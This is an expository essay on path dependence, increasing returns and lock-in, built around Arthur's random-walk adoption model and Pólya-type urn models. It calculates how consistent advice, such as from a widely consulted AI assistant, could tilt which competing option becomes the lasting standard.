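# Path dependence and early advice: how small pushes can select lasting standards

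## What increasing returns, path dependence and lock-in mean

Path dependence means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Economists and political scientists use the idea to explain how a society comes to share one technical standard, practice or institution when others would have worked, and why it may keep that choice long after the original reasons for it have gone. In the best-studied cases, an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, so an early lead can grow until nearly everyone uses the same thing.

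The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, illustrated this with an imagined island where cars all arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road, with no bias toward either. At first the proportions on each side vary at random. But each driver does better on the side that more of the others use, so if one side gets far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too and everyone ends up on the same side. An observer who knew all about the drivers' preferences could predict that one side would win, but not which.

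Arthur went on to model people choosing between rival technologies and found that such choices typically have four features. One is possible inefficiency. Every driver chooses sensibly, yet the side of the road they settle on need not be the better one. Swedes, for example, used to drive on the left while all their neighbours drove on the right. More than 90 percent of them drove cars with the steering wheel on the left, which led to many head-on collisions when they overtook on narrow roads.

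The outcome is also inflexible, meaning that small inducements to individuals will not shift it. Sweden, for example, could not have moved from driving on the left to driving on the right by paying drivers to switch one at a time. In a 1955 referendum, 83 percent of voters chose to stay on the left. Parliament approved the change anyway in 1963, and the whole country switched at five in the morning on 3 September 1967.

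Unpredictability means that the observer on the island cannot predict the winner, even with complete knowledge of what people want and what each option costs. Arthur's last feature is dependence on history, which he calls non-ergodicity. If someone tosses a fair coin ten thousand times, an odd run in the first ten tosses barely changes the final share of heads. On the island, an odd run among the first drivers can permanently decide which side wins. Arthur adds that it would then be a mistake to explain the result by saying that the winning side was better.

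In such a story, a small event decides the outcome. Arthur defines a small event as one that is outside the observer's knowledge and too minor for the observer's model to include. On the island, it might be a dog running into the road or the position of some traffic lights. Arthur reasons that an observer with infinitely detailed knowledge of these things could work out the winning side in advance. "Small" therefore refers to what the model leaves out. An influence that an observer can measure beforehand, and that pushes every adopter the same way, is not a small event in this sense, however slight its effect on each adopter.

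### Where increasing returns come from

An option has increasing returns to adoption when it becomes more valuable to the next adopter as more people adopt it. Standard economic theory mostly assumes the reverse, diminishing returns. Arthur's *Increasing Returns* gives the example of Norway, which has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric dams. Once builders have used them, further dams cost more, so hydroelectricity and oil share the market. Under diminishing returns, a lead tends to correct itself.

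Increasing returns have several sources, and a technology may draw on more than one. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called the improvement that comes with experience in the field "learning by using". Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved quickly once actual designs had been flown. Arthur suspects that learning by using also decided which engine cars would use. Between 1896 and 1898, one or two gasoline models appeared that were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds moved into gasoline, and steam never caught up. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam system could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel, but this was a design on paper, and Arthur advises caution about such engineering claims. Still, the example shows why we can't infer which of two technologies was the better bet at the start just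 by comparing them now, when one has had decades of development and the other has not.

A network effect is a kind of increasing returns in which users benefit from using what other users use. The island is a pure case, since neither side of the road improves with use. Economists call the result a convention, which Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, describes as a pattern of behaviour that everyone follows because it is in each person's interest to do so when the others do. Lacking a convention can cause mundane problems. Young notes that New South Wales and Victoria long had railways of different widths, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical changeover.

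Complementary products and skills create increasing returns less directly. In the early 1980s, Microsoft's DOS was one of several competing operating systems for personal computers. According to *Increasing Returns and the New World of Business* (Arthur, 1996), the growing number of DOS users led software companies such as Lotus to write programs for it, and those programs attracted more users, even though computer professionals derided DOS. Skills accumulate in the same way. An airline that has trained its pilots and mechanics on Airbus planes need only update that training when it buys the next Airbus model.

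Expectations alone can determine which product becomes the standard. People who fear being left with an abandoned product try to pick the one that others will pick, and Arthur pointed out in a 1983 paper that a belief about the likely winner can become self-fulfilling even when there is little basis for it. Advice therefore matters in two ways, because a recommendation may give people information about both an option's quality and what others will use.

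Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, takes a similar list from Arthur's later work, which includes large set-up costs as a source of increasing returns. By Arthur's figures, Microsoft spent about $50 million on the first disk of Windows and $3 on each one after that, so every further sale lowered the average cost per disk. Pierson, a political scientist, was interested in the list because all of it applies beyond technology. New organisations and rules also have large set-up costs, and people learn how they work and adjust their plans to them.

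### When an early lead lasts

Writers often treat increasing returns and path dependence as the same thing, which causes confusion. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when remote events, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. The economic historian Douglas Puffert says more plainly that outcomes depend on the path of previous outcomes as well as on current conditions. Neither definition includes increasing returns. Pierson prefers to reserve "path dependence" for self-reinforcing processes, arguing that the broader sense may mean little more than that history matters.

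Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, goes further and argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. They are not necessary because any constraint can produce it. If a budget or a piece of land has room for only one thing, an early choice shuts out later ones whether or not it grows more attractive. A case in Arthur's 1983 paper shows that increasing returns are not sufficient. If all adopters have the same tastes and both technologies improve with use, the first adopter takes the one that is better at the outset, which makes it better still for the next adopter, who also takes it, and so on. Returns rise throughout, but the order in which people arrive makes no difference. Chance affects the outcome only where adopters differ in what they prefer or where, as on the island, they have no preference.

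Page also separates the effect of history on what happens next from its effect on where a process ends up. An early event can change people's choices for years without changing the long-run result. So a finding that advice changes what people buy this year does not establish that it changes which option becomes the standard.

Lock-in is a state in which one option leads by so much that ordinary incentives no longer bring adopters to a rival. Arthur explains it through taxes and subsidies. Once a market has locked in, each newcomer takes the leading technology, the gap in value keeps widening, and a small subsidy to the loser doesn't change later choices. A large subsidy can work, but it may drive out the former leader entirely, so a government that wanted to keep both road and rail freight healthy would struggle to find the right amount.

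A switching cost is the money, time or retraining an adopter needs to move to another option. Switching costs and network effects both discourage people from switching, but for different reasons. A typist may refuse to learn a new keyboard because of the retraining, even if every office has bought one. Network effects make it foolish for a driver to change sides of the road alone, even with no switching cost.

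The economic historian Paul David combined these elements into three conditions under which a technology locks in. He drew them from the history of the typewriter keyboard, and Puffert applies them to railway gauge, the width between the rails.

- Technical interrelatedness: the parts of a system have to fit one another. Wheels must match the track, and since a railway almost never replaces all its track and all its rolling stock at once, each worn-out part gives way to another of the same gauge.
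- Economies of scale in a common technique: the technique becomes cheaper or more useful to each user as others take it up. Railways that share a gauge save money on every shipment that crosses from one company's lines to another's.
- Investment that is hard to reverse: David's phrase is "quasi-irreversibility", and he applied it to typists, who could not cheaply unlearn a keyboard. For a railway the equivalent is the cost of converting its lines and trains.

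In Puffert's account, hard-to-reverse investment creates the switching cost, and interrelated parts and shared benefits make gradual change impractical. Rapid change is expensive because many separate owners have to agree to it and act together.

Lock-in is not necessarily permanent. Arthur wrote in 1996 that a lock-in like DOS's lasts only as long as its wave of technology, and that a new product often has to be two or three times better in price, speed or convenience to dislodge an established rival. He gave no data for that figure, so it is best read as a rule of thumb.

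### Where the idea came from

Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that a market in which large firms have lower costs would go to whichever firm first got a good start, but economists still lacked a way to explain how one of several possible outcomes comes about. In *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, Arthur (1994) recalls that his approach, which treats the choice among outcomes as a process subject to small random events, fell into place over a few weeks in late 1979. He wrote it up in 1983 as a working paper of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. The *American Economic Review* rejected the paper twice, under different editors, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* rejected it once. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989, after a second appeal, as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

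By then David's 1985 article had made the idea familiar. David and Arthur had met at Stanford, where Arthur was already using the keyboard as an example in his talks. For the sake of argument, David raised the usual objection that if a better keyboard existed, people would be using it. They argued about it for two years, and in late 1984 David began to research the history of typewriters. In the article, he credits Arthur's model with showing how much chance events near the start of such a process can affect its outcome.

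### Advice from a single source

Arthur's 1983 paper assumes that the competing technologies are open to all and that nobody tries to influence the choice strategically. In real markets, salesmen and consultants do try, but each reaches a limited number of clients, and rival products have salesmen too. An AI assistant that millions of people consult can give the same answer to most of the early adopters choosing among versions of a new product or practice, and that advice might decide which version becomes the standard.

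Planted leads and consistent advice are different kinds of push. A planted lead is a one-off head start, such as a thousand free copies of one product, after which adopters choose without further interference. Consistent advice favours the same option across many adopters for as long as the choice is open. Much of the literature on small events concerns leads that arise once and by chance, so its findings do not automatically apply to an assistant with a steady preference, which gives consistent advice.

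Consistent advice would select a standard if five conditions held together, and the evidence has to be judged against each of them.

1. Returns rise with adoption. Where they fall, as with Norwegian dams, a lead that advice had created would tend to shrink again.
2. The options are close in merit. If one is plainly better for everybody, it is likely to win in any case, and advice in its favour only speeds things up.
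3. The advice leans one way across adopters. An assistant that recommended each of two options to half the people who asked would merely add to the chance events already at work.
4. Adopters follow the advice. It changes an option's share only through people who would otherwise have chosen something else.
5. Nothing later corrects the result. A much better rival may appear, a company may spend heavily to win users over, the assistant's own advice may change, or a government may step in, as Sweden's did against the wishes of most of those who had voted.

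## Arthur's adoption model and the effect of consistent advice

Arthur's model of technology choice is simple enough that anyone can calculate by hand how much a small push changes an option's chance of becoming the standard. According to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, the 1989 article that made the model famous has more than 13,000 citations.

### Two kinds of adopter

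Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Arthur supposes that people keep their old equipment until it wears out, then must immediately choose A or B and stay with it. If both were equally popular, half of them (the R adopters) would prefer A and the other half (the S adopters) would prefer B. An observer knows everybody's preferences but not when each person's equipment will wear out, so the order in which R and S adopters arrive, which is the only small event in the model, looks to the observer like a series of coin tosses.

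A technology's payoff has a fixed part, which reflects the adopter's taste or circumstances, and a part that grows with the number of people who have already adopted it. In Puffert's example, adapted from the 1989 article, an adopter's favourite technology starts at 10, the other starts at 8, and each adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
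| R adopter (prefers A) | 10 + 0.1 × number who have A | 8 + 0.1 × number who have B |
| S adopter (prefers B) | 8 + 0.1 × number who have A | 10 + 0.1 × number who have B |

The taste gap of 2 points is worth as much as 20 adoptions. If 80 people have A and only 59 have B, an S adopter gets 16 from A and 15.9 from B, and so takes A despite preferring B. R adopters likewise switch to B once it is more than 20 ahead. In general, a group abandons its favourite when the other option's lead exceeds the group's taste gap divided by what each adoption adds to the payoff. At a lead of exactly 20 the payoffs are equal, so that lead settles the market if people break ties by choosing the leader.

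### A random walk with or without barriers

A's lead, the number of people who have A minus the number who have B, is enough to describe the state of this market. While the lead is small, each R adopter raises it by one and each S adopter lowers it by one. To the observer, it therefore moves up or down with equal probability at every step, which mathematicians call a random walk. The returns to adoption determine what happens when the lead grows large.

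Under constant returns, popularity doesn't affect the payoff, so R adopters always choose A and S adopters always choose B. The lead has no upper limit, but it typically grows only in proportion to the square root of the number of adopters. After 10,000 adopters, one technology is typically ahead by about 100, which puts A's share within about half a percentage point of 50 percent.

Under diminishing returns, once A is far enough ahead, even R adopters prefer B, and A's lead shrinks. Arthur calls a limit like this on the lead a reflecting barrier. The lead never gets past it, so the market again ends up evenly divided.

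Increasing returns create two absorbing barriers, one where A leads by 20 and one where B does. Once A leads by 20, S adopters join R adopters in choosing A, so the lead grows with every new arrival and nothing in the model can reverse it. Arthur shows that if adopters keep coming, the lead reaches one barrier or the other with probability one. R and S adopters could avoid both barriers by alternating forever, but that order of arrival has probability zero.

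Lock-in can nevertheless take a long time. With barriers at 20, the average fair walk lasts 20 × 20 = 400 adopters, and doubling the distance quadruples the time. In *Competing Technologies* (2010), Loet Leydesdorff and Peter Van den Besselaar simulated the model with values that put the barriers at 60, which implies an average of 3,600 adopters. All ten of their runs tended to lock-in, though not always within the 10,000 adopters they simulated. When they halved the effect of popularity, which moves the barriers out to 120, many runs ended without lock-in. A real market may likewise run out of customers before either option wins.

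### How much a planted lead is worth

To find A's chance of winning a fair walk, consider A's chance at any given lead. The next adopter will raise the lead by one or lower it by one, with equal probability, so A's chance now is the average of its chances at those two neighbouring leads. A quantity that always equals the average of its neighbours lies on a straight line. A's chance is 0 at B's barrier and 1 at A's own barrier, and in between it rises by the same amount with every step. From an even start, therefore:

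A's chance of winning = distance to B's barrier ÷ (distance to A's barrier + distance to B's barrier)

A is more likely to win when B's barrier is further away, because that barrier is the point at which R adopters give up on A. If R adopters valued A at 12 and B at 8, they would hold out until B was 40 ahead, while S adopters would still give in when A was 20 ahead. A would then win with probability 40/60, or 67 percent, even though the two groups are equally large. A group's favourite is more likely to win if the group prefers it strongly or cares very little about popularity.

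With both barriers at 20, each option has a 50 percent chance of winning. A planted lead of s adoptions raises A's chance to (20 + s)/40, so one extra adoption gives 52.5 percent and ten give 75 percent. Because the formula is linear, an extra adoption adds the same 2.5 percentage points whether it comes first or three-hundredth, provided that neither option has won yet. An early push is safer only because neither option can have won by then.

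Governments sometimes create leads of this kind. The US Department of Agriculture sponsored integrated pest management, an approach to controlling crop pests, for a limited period. Cabral and Kretschmer write in *Standards battles and public policy* that individual farmers gain little by departing from what their neighbours do, and that the industry stayed with the method after the sponsorship ended.

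### Adding consistent advice

Arthur's adopters are perfectly informed when they choose, so they don't need advice. Modelling the effect of advice therefore requires adding adopters who behave differently. Suppose that 2 percent of adopters take A because an adviser recommends it, whatever they would otherwise have chosen. This could happen if one adopter in five consults the same AI assistant and one in ten of those takes its suggestion without further thought. The other 98 percent choose as before, half of them R adopters and half S adopters, so each step now favours A by 51 to 49.

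Half of the followers would have taken A anyway, so the advice changes the choice of only one adopter in a hundred. Under constant returns, A would therefore end up with 51 percent of the market.

Under increasing returns, the lean accumulates. Let p be the probability that the next adopter takes A, here 0.51, and q the probability that the next adopter takes B, here 0.49. A's chance of winning at any lead is now p times its chance one step up plus q times its chance one step down. Rearranging this shows that each step towards A's barrier adds q/p times as much to A's chance as the step before it, so the straight line becomes a curve. Adding up the steps gives the solution to an old problem in probability known as the gambler's ruin. The technical appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives the formula for any starting point and any pair of barriers.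 From an even start, with both barriers at 20, it reduces to:

A's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + (q/p)^20)

The probability that A locks in is about 69 percent when 2 percent of adopters follow the advice, about 83 percent when 4 percent do, and about 98 percent when 10 percent do. The formula is very slightly off because the followers keep choosing A even after B has locked in, so B's barrier is only nearly absorbing.

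How consistent advice compares with a planted lead depends on how far away the barriers are.

| Lead that settles the market | A's chance with a planted lead of 10 | A's chance if 2% follow advice to take A | Average number of adopters before lock-in, with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 69% | 380 |
| 50 | 60% | 88% | 1,900 |
| 100 | 55% | 98% | 4,800 |

A planted lead of ten adoptions matters less as the barriers move apart, because it covers a smaller share of the distance to them. Consistent advice matters more, because it reaches more adopters before the contest ends. One follower has no more effect than one planted adoption. In the top row, the 380 adopters include about eight followers on average, and planting a lead of eight would have given A almost exactly the same chance. In the bottom row there are nearly a hundred followers, and the adviser did not have to choose that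 number in advance or pay for it.

Advice must last and go unopposed to have its full effect. If the same 2 percent followed it for only the first 100 adopters, it would be equivalent to a planted lead of about two adopters, and A's chance would be 55 percent instead of 69 percent. If a second adviser persuaded another 2 percent to take B, the walk would be fair again.

Advice matters less when increasing returns are stronger. Stronger returns bring the barriers closer together, so the market locks in sooner and a steady push, whether from advice or real merit, has less time to outweigh luck. If each adoption added 0.2 instead of 0.1, a lead of 10 would settle the market, and A's chance of winning with 2 percent following the advice would drop from 69 to 60 percent. *Backing the Wrong Horse*, a study of technology choice under increasing returns, reports similar results from simulations,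 in which the more a technology improves with use, the sooner the market locks in and the more likely an inferior technology is to win.

### After lock-in

Once B has locked in, advice to take A has almost no effect. If another 1,000 people choose after B's lead reaches 20, the 2 percent who follow the advice take A, everyone else takes B, and B's lead grows to 980. At that point even an R adopter gets 96 points more from B than from A. The lead would shrink only if more than half of new adopters followed the advice. If 60 percent followed it, another 4,800 people would have to choose before the lead fell back to 20.

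Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar tested how hard it is to break a simulated lock-in. After A had taken two-thirds of a market of more than 2,000 adopters, they made B roughly ten times as appealing to both groups and A ten times less so, as if B's makers had achieved a breakthrough. The lock-in survived in every run, and only another tenfold change in the values broke it. Removing the effect of popularity for S adopters worked much better, and the market tended to return to balance. They conclude that anyone trying to undo a lock-in should work on what makes popularity valuable instead of on the quality of the losing technology. One way to do this, for a product whose advantage lies in its network of users, would be to make rival products work with that network.

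Breaking a lock-in may also take a push from outside the market. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, argue that lock-in occurs when the market and the technology reinforce each other, and that a third force, such as political decision-making, has to disrupt them. Their argument rests on abstract equations, not data about particular markets, but it fits Sweden's change of driving side, which parliament imposed.

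### Subsidies and timing

A small subsidy before lock-in moves the barriers. If a government paid 0.5 points to anyone who took A, S adopters would switch to A when it led by 15 instead of 20, and R adopters would switch to B only when it led by 25. A's chance would rise to 25/40, or 62.5 percent, the same as with a planted lead of five. While the contest is close, the subsidy changes nobody's choice, because it is smaller than the 2-point gap in taste. The same applies to advice that makes everyone think slightly better of A. Advice biases every step of the walk only if it changes some people's choices while the contest is close, either because they follow it outright or because they had almost no preference to begin with.

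Arthur is cautious about policy. Under diminishing returns, he thinks it is usually best to let the market reveal the better choice. Under increasing returns, the market may not select the better technology, because each person takes the best one available at the time and nobody has a reason to explore one that is promising but undeveloped. He considers giving early adopters a right, much like a patent, to compensation from those who benefit later. A narrow right would be easy to get round, and a broad one, such as a right covering all steam propulsion, would discourage others from exploring. Governments could fund the exploration instead, but they may not know which technologies will eventually repay it, and trying many is expensive. If a government clearly favours one technology, he recommends tilting the process towards it at the outset. He adds that timing is crucial under increasing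 returns but matters little under diminishing returns.

Arthur (1999), in *Complexity and the Economy*, made the same point more generally, advising governments to use "a nudging hand" rather than force an outcome or leave everything to the market. A widely used assistant that consistently favoured one option would give such a nudge, possibly without anyone having decided which option it should favour.

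Governments often don't know which option is better. Luís Cabral and Tobias Kretschmer model a policymaker who doesn't know which of two standards the majority of adopters prefer. Since the majority tilts every step of the walk, the chance that its standard wins follows the same formula as for consistent advice. With a 51 to 49 majority and barriers at 20, it is 69 percent. The policymaker may intervene once, by arranging a batch of adoptions. Cabral and Kretschmer find that a policymaker who cares only about present users should back the leader immediately, since most of them already use it. One who cares only about future users should help the trailing standard by enough to halve the lead, because the leader will probably win anyway if it is better.

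The patient policymaker should also wait until the leader is about to lock in, because each choice before then gives information about what people prefer. After lock-in everyone chooses the same standard, so later choices add nothing. Even this ideal intervention helps little when the majority is slim. In the 51 to 49 example, it raises the better standard's chance of winning from 69 to about 73 percent.

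Advice would undermine that policy, which relies on an early lead being evidence of what most people prefer. Officials who knew only the number of adoptions could not tell whether a 51 to 49 lean came from an adviser or from people's own tastes, however long they waited.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Arthur deliberately simplified his model in several ways. His adopters do not look ahead, though he noted in 1989 that well-founded expectations about what others will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in. Nobody owns or promotes either technology, and the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that the owner of a better one could win early customers by selling below cost. Each person also chooses only once, which is reasonable for a railway gauge but less so for software sold by monthly subscription. If people choose again regularly, a past lead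 matters less unless switching is expensive, and advice can influence the choice at each renewal.

The two technologies are also evenly matched, since each is the favourite of half the adopters. Advice achieves much less where everyone has the same favourite. Puffert reproduces a second example of Arthur's, in which A is initially worth 10 to everybody and gains 0.1 per adoption, while B is initially worth 4 and gains 0.3. B would be the better choice for a large population, since it is worth more than A once each has more than 30 adopters. But because tastes are identical, everyone takes A. If 2 percent followed advice to take B, B would gain only 0.6 points for every 100 adopters while A gained 9.8. More than a quarter of all adopters would have to follow the advice before B could catch up. A planted lead would work better, because 21 early adoptions of B would be enough to make it everyone's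 choice.

Arthur checked several variations of the model. The qualitative results hold with more than two technologies or with unequal numbers of R and S adopters. If every adopter has slightly different tastes, people switch gradually as the lead grows instead of all at once at a sharp barrier, and lock-in then requires further conditions.

If each technology gains from adoption at its own rate, the barriers can widen as the market grows, so that a technology needs a larger lead to win people over. In a fair random walk, the lead typically grows only as the square root of the number of adopters, so if the barriers widen much faster than that, chance alone may never reach them. Consistent advice increases the lead in proportion to the number of adopters, so the lead would eventually overtake any barrier that grows more slowly than the market. Advice could therefore settle markets that chance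 would leave open.

Consistent advice fails to produce lock-in when the barrier to it grows as fast as the market, unless enough people follow the advice. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar assumed that people cannot perceive a lead smaller than 5 percent of the market, and choose by taste when the lead is below that. A lead of 60 was no longer enough by itself, and lock-in disappeared in nine of their ten runs. The outcome was similar when people gave up their favourite only for a gain of at least 5 percent. If 2 percent of adopters follow the advice, the lead moves towards 2 percent of the market, so A would normally end up with about 51 percent, unless A or B had an unusual run of luck at the start. If 10 percent follow it, the lead would move towards 10 percent, and lock-in would be very likely.

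Returns may also level off. Arthur points out that if technologies stop improving with experience, the market gradually comes to resemble one with constant returns, and both technologies can share it. Suppose that in Puffert's first example the payoffs stop rising after 10 adoptions. Popularity can then add at most 1 point, which is less than the 2-point gap in taste, so everyone keeps choosing the technology they prefer. If the payoffs stop rising after 50 adoptions, S adopters will take A only while fewer than 30 people have B. A therefore has to get 20 ahead very early, but a fair contest takes 400 adopters on average to produce a lead that large. Most contests would end with the market shared, and advice that 2 percent of adopters followed would raise A's market share by about one percentage point.

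## Urn models: when popularity feeds on itself strongly enough to lock in

In Arthur's random walk, a market locks in once one option leads by a fixed number of people, so a lead of 20 is decisive whether 100 or 100,000 people have chosen. Adopters often respond instead to a proportion, such as market share, and urn models describe that response. Each adoption adds a ball to an urn, with one colour for each option, and the chance that the next ball is red depends on the proportion of red balls already there. With such a model, one can calculate how strongly people must respond to popularity before an early lead becomes permanent, and how much steady advice it takes to overcome that lead.

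### The Pólya urn

The simplest urn model is named after the mathematician George Pólya, who used it to model the spread of infectious disease. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so a second red has probability 2/3, and a third red after that has probability 3/4. Three reds in a row have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the probability of three heads from a fair coin. Two reds and a black can come in three orders, each with probability 1/12, for a total of 1/4. After three draws, zero, one, two and three reds are all equally likely. After 1,000 draws, each of the 1,001 possible numbers of reds is equally likely too. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle,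 2007) shows that this follows because the probability of a sequence of draws depends on how many reds it contains and not on their order.

The share of red balls eventually settles, because each new ball makes less difference than the one before. In an urn with five balls of each colour, one more red ball raises red's share by 4.5 percentage points. With 5,000 of each, it raises the share by 0.005 points. The share is equally likely to settle anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so a rerun would almost certainly settle at a different value.

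Pemantle notes that researchers in many fields have rediscovered this behaviour, and that economists have often called it "lock-in". It is an extreme case of path dependence, but only the number of balls already in the urn holds the share in place. If red settles at 70 percent, 30 percent of new adopters still choose black.

If 70 percent of the balls are red, the next ball is red with probability 70 percent, so red's share stays the same on average. Adding ten red balls to the opening pair makes red 11 of the 12 balls, and red's final share then averages 92 percent. Adding the same ten when the urn already holds 500 of each colour raises the average to only 50.5 percent. When people respond to shares, a planted lead therefore has a much larger effect at the start, whereas in Arthur's walk an extra adoption had the same effect at any time before lock-in.

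### Adding a constant push

Suppose that a fraction e of adopters always take red because an adviser recommends it, while the rest behave as before. If red's share is x, then:

probability that the next ball is red = e + (1 − e)x

Red's share x can settle only where the probability of adding a red ball equals x, because otherwise new balls would keep moving it. With any push e toward red, however small, that happens only at x = 100 percent. Red's share will therefore approach 100 percent in every rerun, and the randomness of the Pólya urn no longer affects the final result.

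The approach is extremely slow, though. The next ball is black with probability (1 − e) times black's share, so when the urn holds N balls, one more draw reduces black's expected share by a fraction of about e/N, which gets smaller as the urn fills. Over n draws, the expected share shrinks roughly as n to the power −e. If e is 2 percent, a million draws bring black's average share down from 50 percent to about 39 percent, and halving it would take more than a quadrillion draws.

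*The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) gives a general solution for rules like this one, in which the probability is a linear function of the share. Under that solution, the effect depends on how many times larger the market grows after the push begins. With 2 percent following the advice, each doubling of the market removes about 1.4 percent of black's remaining share. If the adviser arrives after 1,000 people have chosen, with the market evenly split, black still has about 44 percent when a million have chosen.

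This is still a bigger effect than the same advice would have without social influence. In the urn, red averages 61 percent after a million draws, compared with 51 percent under constant returns, because people who ignore the adviser copy those who listen. If 10 percent follow the advice, red averages about 86 percent after a million draws.

A competing adviser changes the long-run share. If 2 percent always take red and 1 percent always take black, the share approaches two-thirds red, whatever happened at the start. Pemantle describes a related urn, studied by the mathematician Bernard Friedman in 1949, in which each draw adds balls of both colours. Even if every draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other, the urn eventually becomes half red and half black. But by Franchini's formula, a millionfold increase in the number of balls would remove less than 3 percent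 of an initial imbalance. A result about the long-run share may therefore be true but have little relevance to any market within a human lifetime.

### Influence curves and resting shares

In the Pólya urn, the probability that the next adopter picks an option equals the option's current share. More generally, this probability can be any function f of the share. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) call f the influence curve in *The marginal majority effect*. Because f is an average over the whole population, it can combine people who ignore popularity with people who follow the crowd.

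If n people have already chosen and A's share is x, then:

expected change in A's share = (f(x) − x) / (n + 1)

Suppose that 80 of the first 100 adopters took A, but only 60 percent of people choose A when it has an 80 percent share. After the next adopter, A's expected share is 79.8 percent. It will keep drifting down until it equals the probability that the next adopter chooses A.

A graph of the influence curve shows where A's share can settle. The horizontal axis is A's share, and the vertical axis is the probability that the next adopter takes A. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A's share tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal, because A attracts more than its current share of new adopters there, and tends to fall where the curve is below it.

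If the influence curve crosses the diagonal from above, reading left to right, the share is stable at the crossing, because it rises when slightly below that point and falls when slightly above it. If the curve crosses from below, the crossing is a tipping point, because small departures tend to grow. The Pólya urn's influence curve is the diagonal itself, so its share can settle at any value.

Bruce Hill, David Lane and William Sudderth proved in 1980 that, for a continuous influence curve, the share always converges to a point where the curve meets the diagonal. They also showed that the share has a positive probability of converging to any stable crossing, as long as the curve stays strictly between 0 and 1. Pemantle later proved that the share has no chance of settling at a tipping point, since random variation eventually pushes it off. Brian Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski began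 applying such urns to increasing returns in 1983. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) states the result as a condition that the curve's slope at the final share can't be greater than 1, the slope of the diagonal.

Early luck matters much more than late luck because of the n + 1 in the formula. The average drift adds up like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit, so even a weak pull will eventually bring the share to a resting point. The variance from chance adds up like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds 1.65. Chance can therefore determine which resting share the market approaches, but it has less and less power to move the market away.

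One of Arthur's examples shows how a curve with two stable shares might arise. Each new customer asks three randomly chosen past customers what they bought and buys what most of them did. If A's share is x, the probability that at least two of the three bought A is 3x² − 2x³. At a 60 percent share, this is 65 percent, so A's lead tends to grow. An even split is a tipping point, and one product ends up with the whole market.

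Franchini also describes a version in which customers sometimes go against the majority of their sample. If they follow the majority more than five times in six, there are still two stable market shares, but neither is a monopoly. If they follow it nine times in ten, for example, the leader's share settles at about 85 percent. If they follow it less than five times in six, early leads fade and the market returns to an even split.

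Advice can remove one of the resting shares. Suppose that a fraction e of customers always buy A, and the rest copy the majority of their sample of three. A's share can always approach 100 percent. Any other resting share or tipping point must satisfy

2(1 − e)x² − (1 − e)x + e = 0

which has solutions only if e is at most 1/9. So if more than one customer in nine follows the advice, A's victory is certain in the long run. If only 2 percent follow it, B can still win and keep about 98 percent of the market, but the tipping point moves from 50 percent to about 48 percent. In the Pólya urn, by contrast, any fraction of followers is enough, because copying in exact proportion never gives the leader an extra advantage.

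The same reasoning gives an exact threshold for Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar's simulated market, where people could not perceive a lead smaller than 5 percent. The influence curve is flat around an even split, so advice can move A's share out of the flat part only if more than 5 percent of adopters follow it.

### How much advice it takes with a smooth curve

Researchers often use a logistic curve to describe social influence. It has the form

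f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(2x − 1) − h))

where b measures how strongly people respond to popularity and h favours one option over the other. A positive h could mean either that A is better or that advisers lean towards it.

When h = 0, people choose evenly between equally popular options. In this case, if A's share is 60 percent, the next adopter takes A with probability 55 percent when b is 1 and 65 percent when b is 3. The curve's slope at an even split is b/2, so the curve is steeper than the diagonal there only if b is more than 2. When b is less than 2, an even split is the only resting share, and every early lead eventually fades even though people copy one another.

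A planted lead can take a very long time to fade. Near a resting share where the curve has slope s, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to the market's size raised to the power −(1 − s). To halve the gap, the market must grow fourfold if b is 1 and about a thousandfold if b is 1.8. The lead could last for a product's whole life without any lock-in.

When b is above 2, there are two stable resting shares, and early luck determines which one A reaches. At b = 3, A ends up with about 93 percent or about 7 percent. Mori and Hisakado (2015), in *Correlation function for generalized Pólya urns*, measured how much the first choice matters by calculating the probabilities for up to 400,000 successive adopters. The link between the first adopter's choice and later ones fades to nothing if there is only one resting share, but some of it remains permanently if there are two.

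Advice that favours A raises the whole curve. At b = 3, if it raises the probability of choosing A at an even split from 50 to 55 percent, B can still win, with a resting share of about 90 percent. But the tipping point falls from 50 to about 40 percent, so A can recover from an early deficit that would otherwise have let B win. If the advice is strong enough to raise the even-split probability to about 60 percent, the resting share at which B wins suddenly disappears. By then A's losing share has risen from 7 percent without advice to about 21 percent, where it meets the tipping point. A then has only one resting share, at about 96 percent.

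At b = 2.2, A's share would settle at about 75 or 25 percent without a lean. A much smaller lean, raising the probability of choosing A at an even split to 51 percent, is enough to remove the lower resting share. The same 51 to 49 lean gave A a 69 percent chance of winning Arthur's random walk with barriers at 20.

| Strength of popularity (b) | A's resting shares without advice | Even-split probability of choosing A that rules out a win for B | Share of adopters always taking A that rules out a win for B |
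|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 75% or 25% | 51% | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 86% or 14% | 54% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 93% or 7% | 60% | 8.9% |
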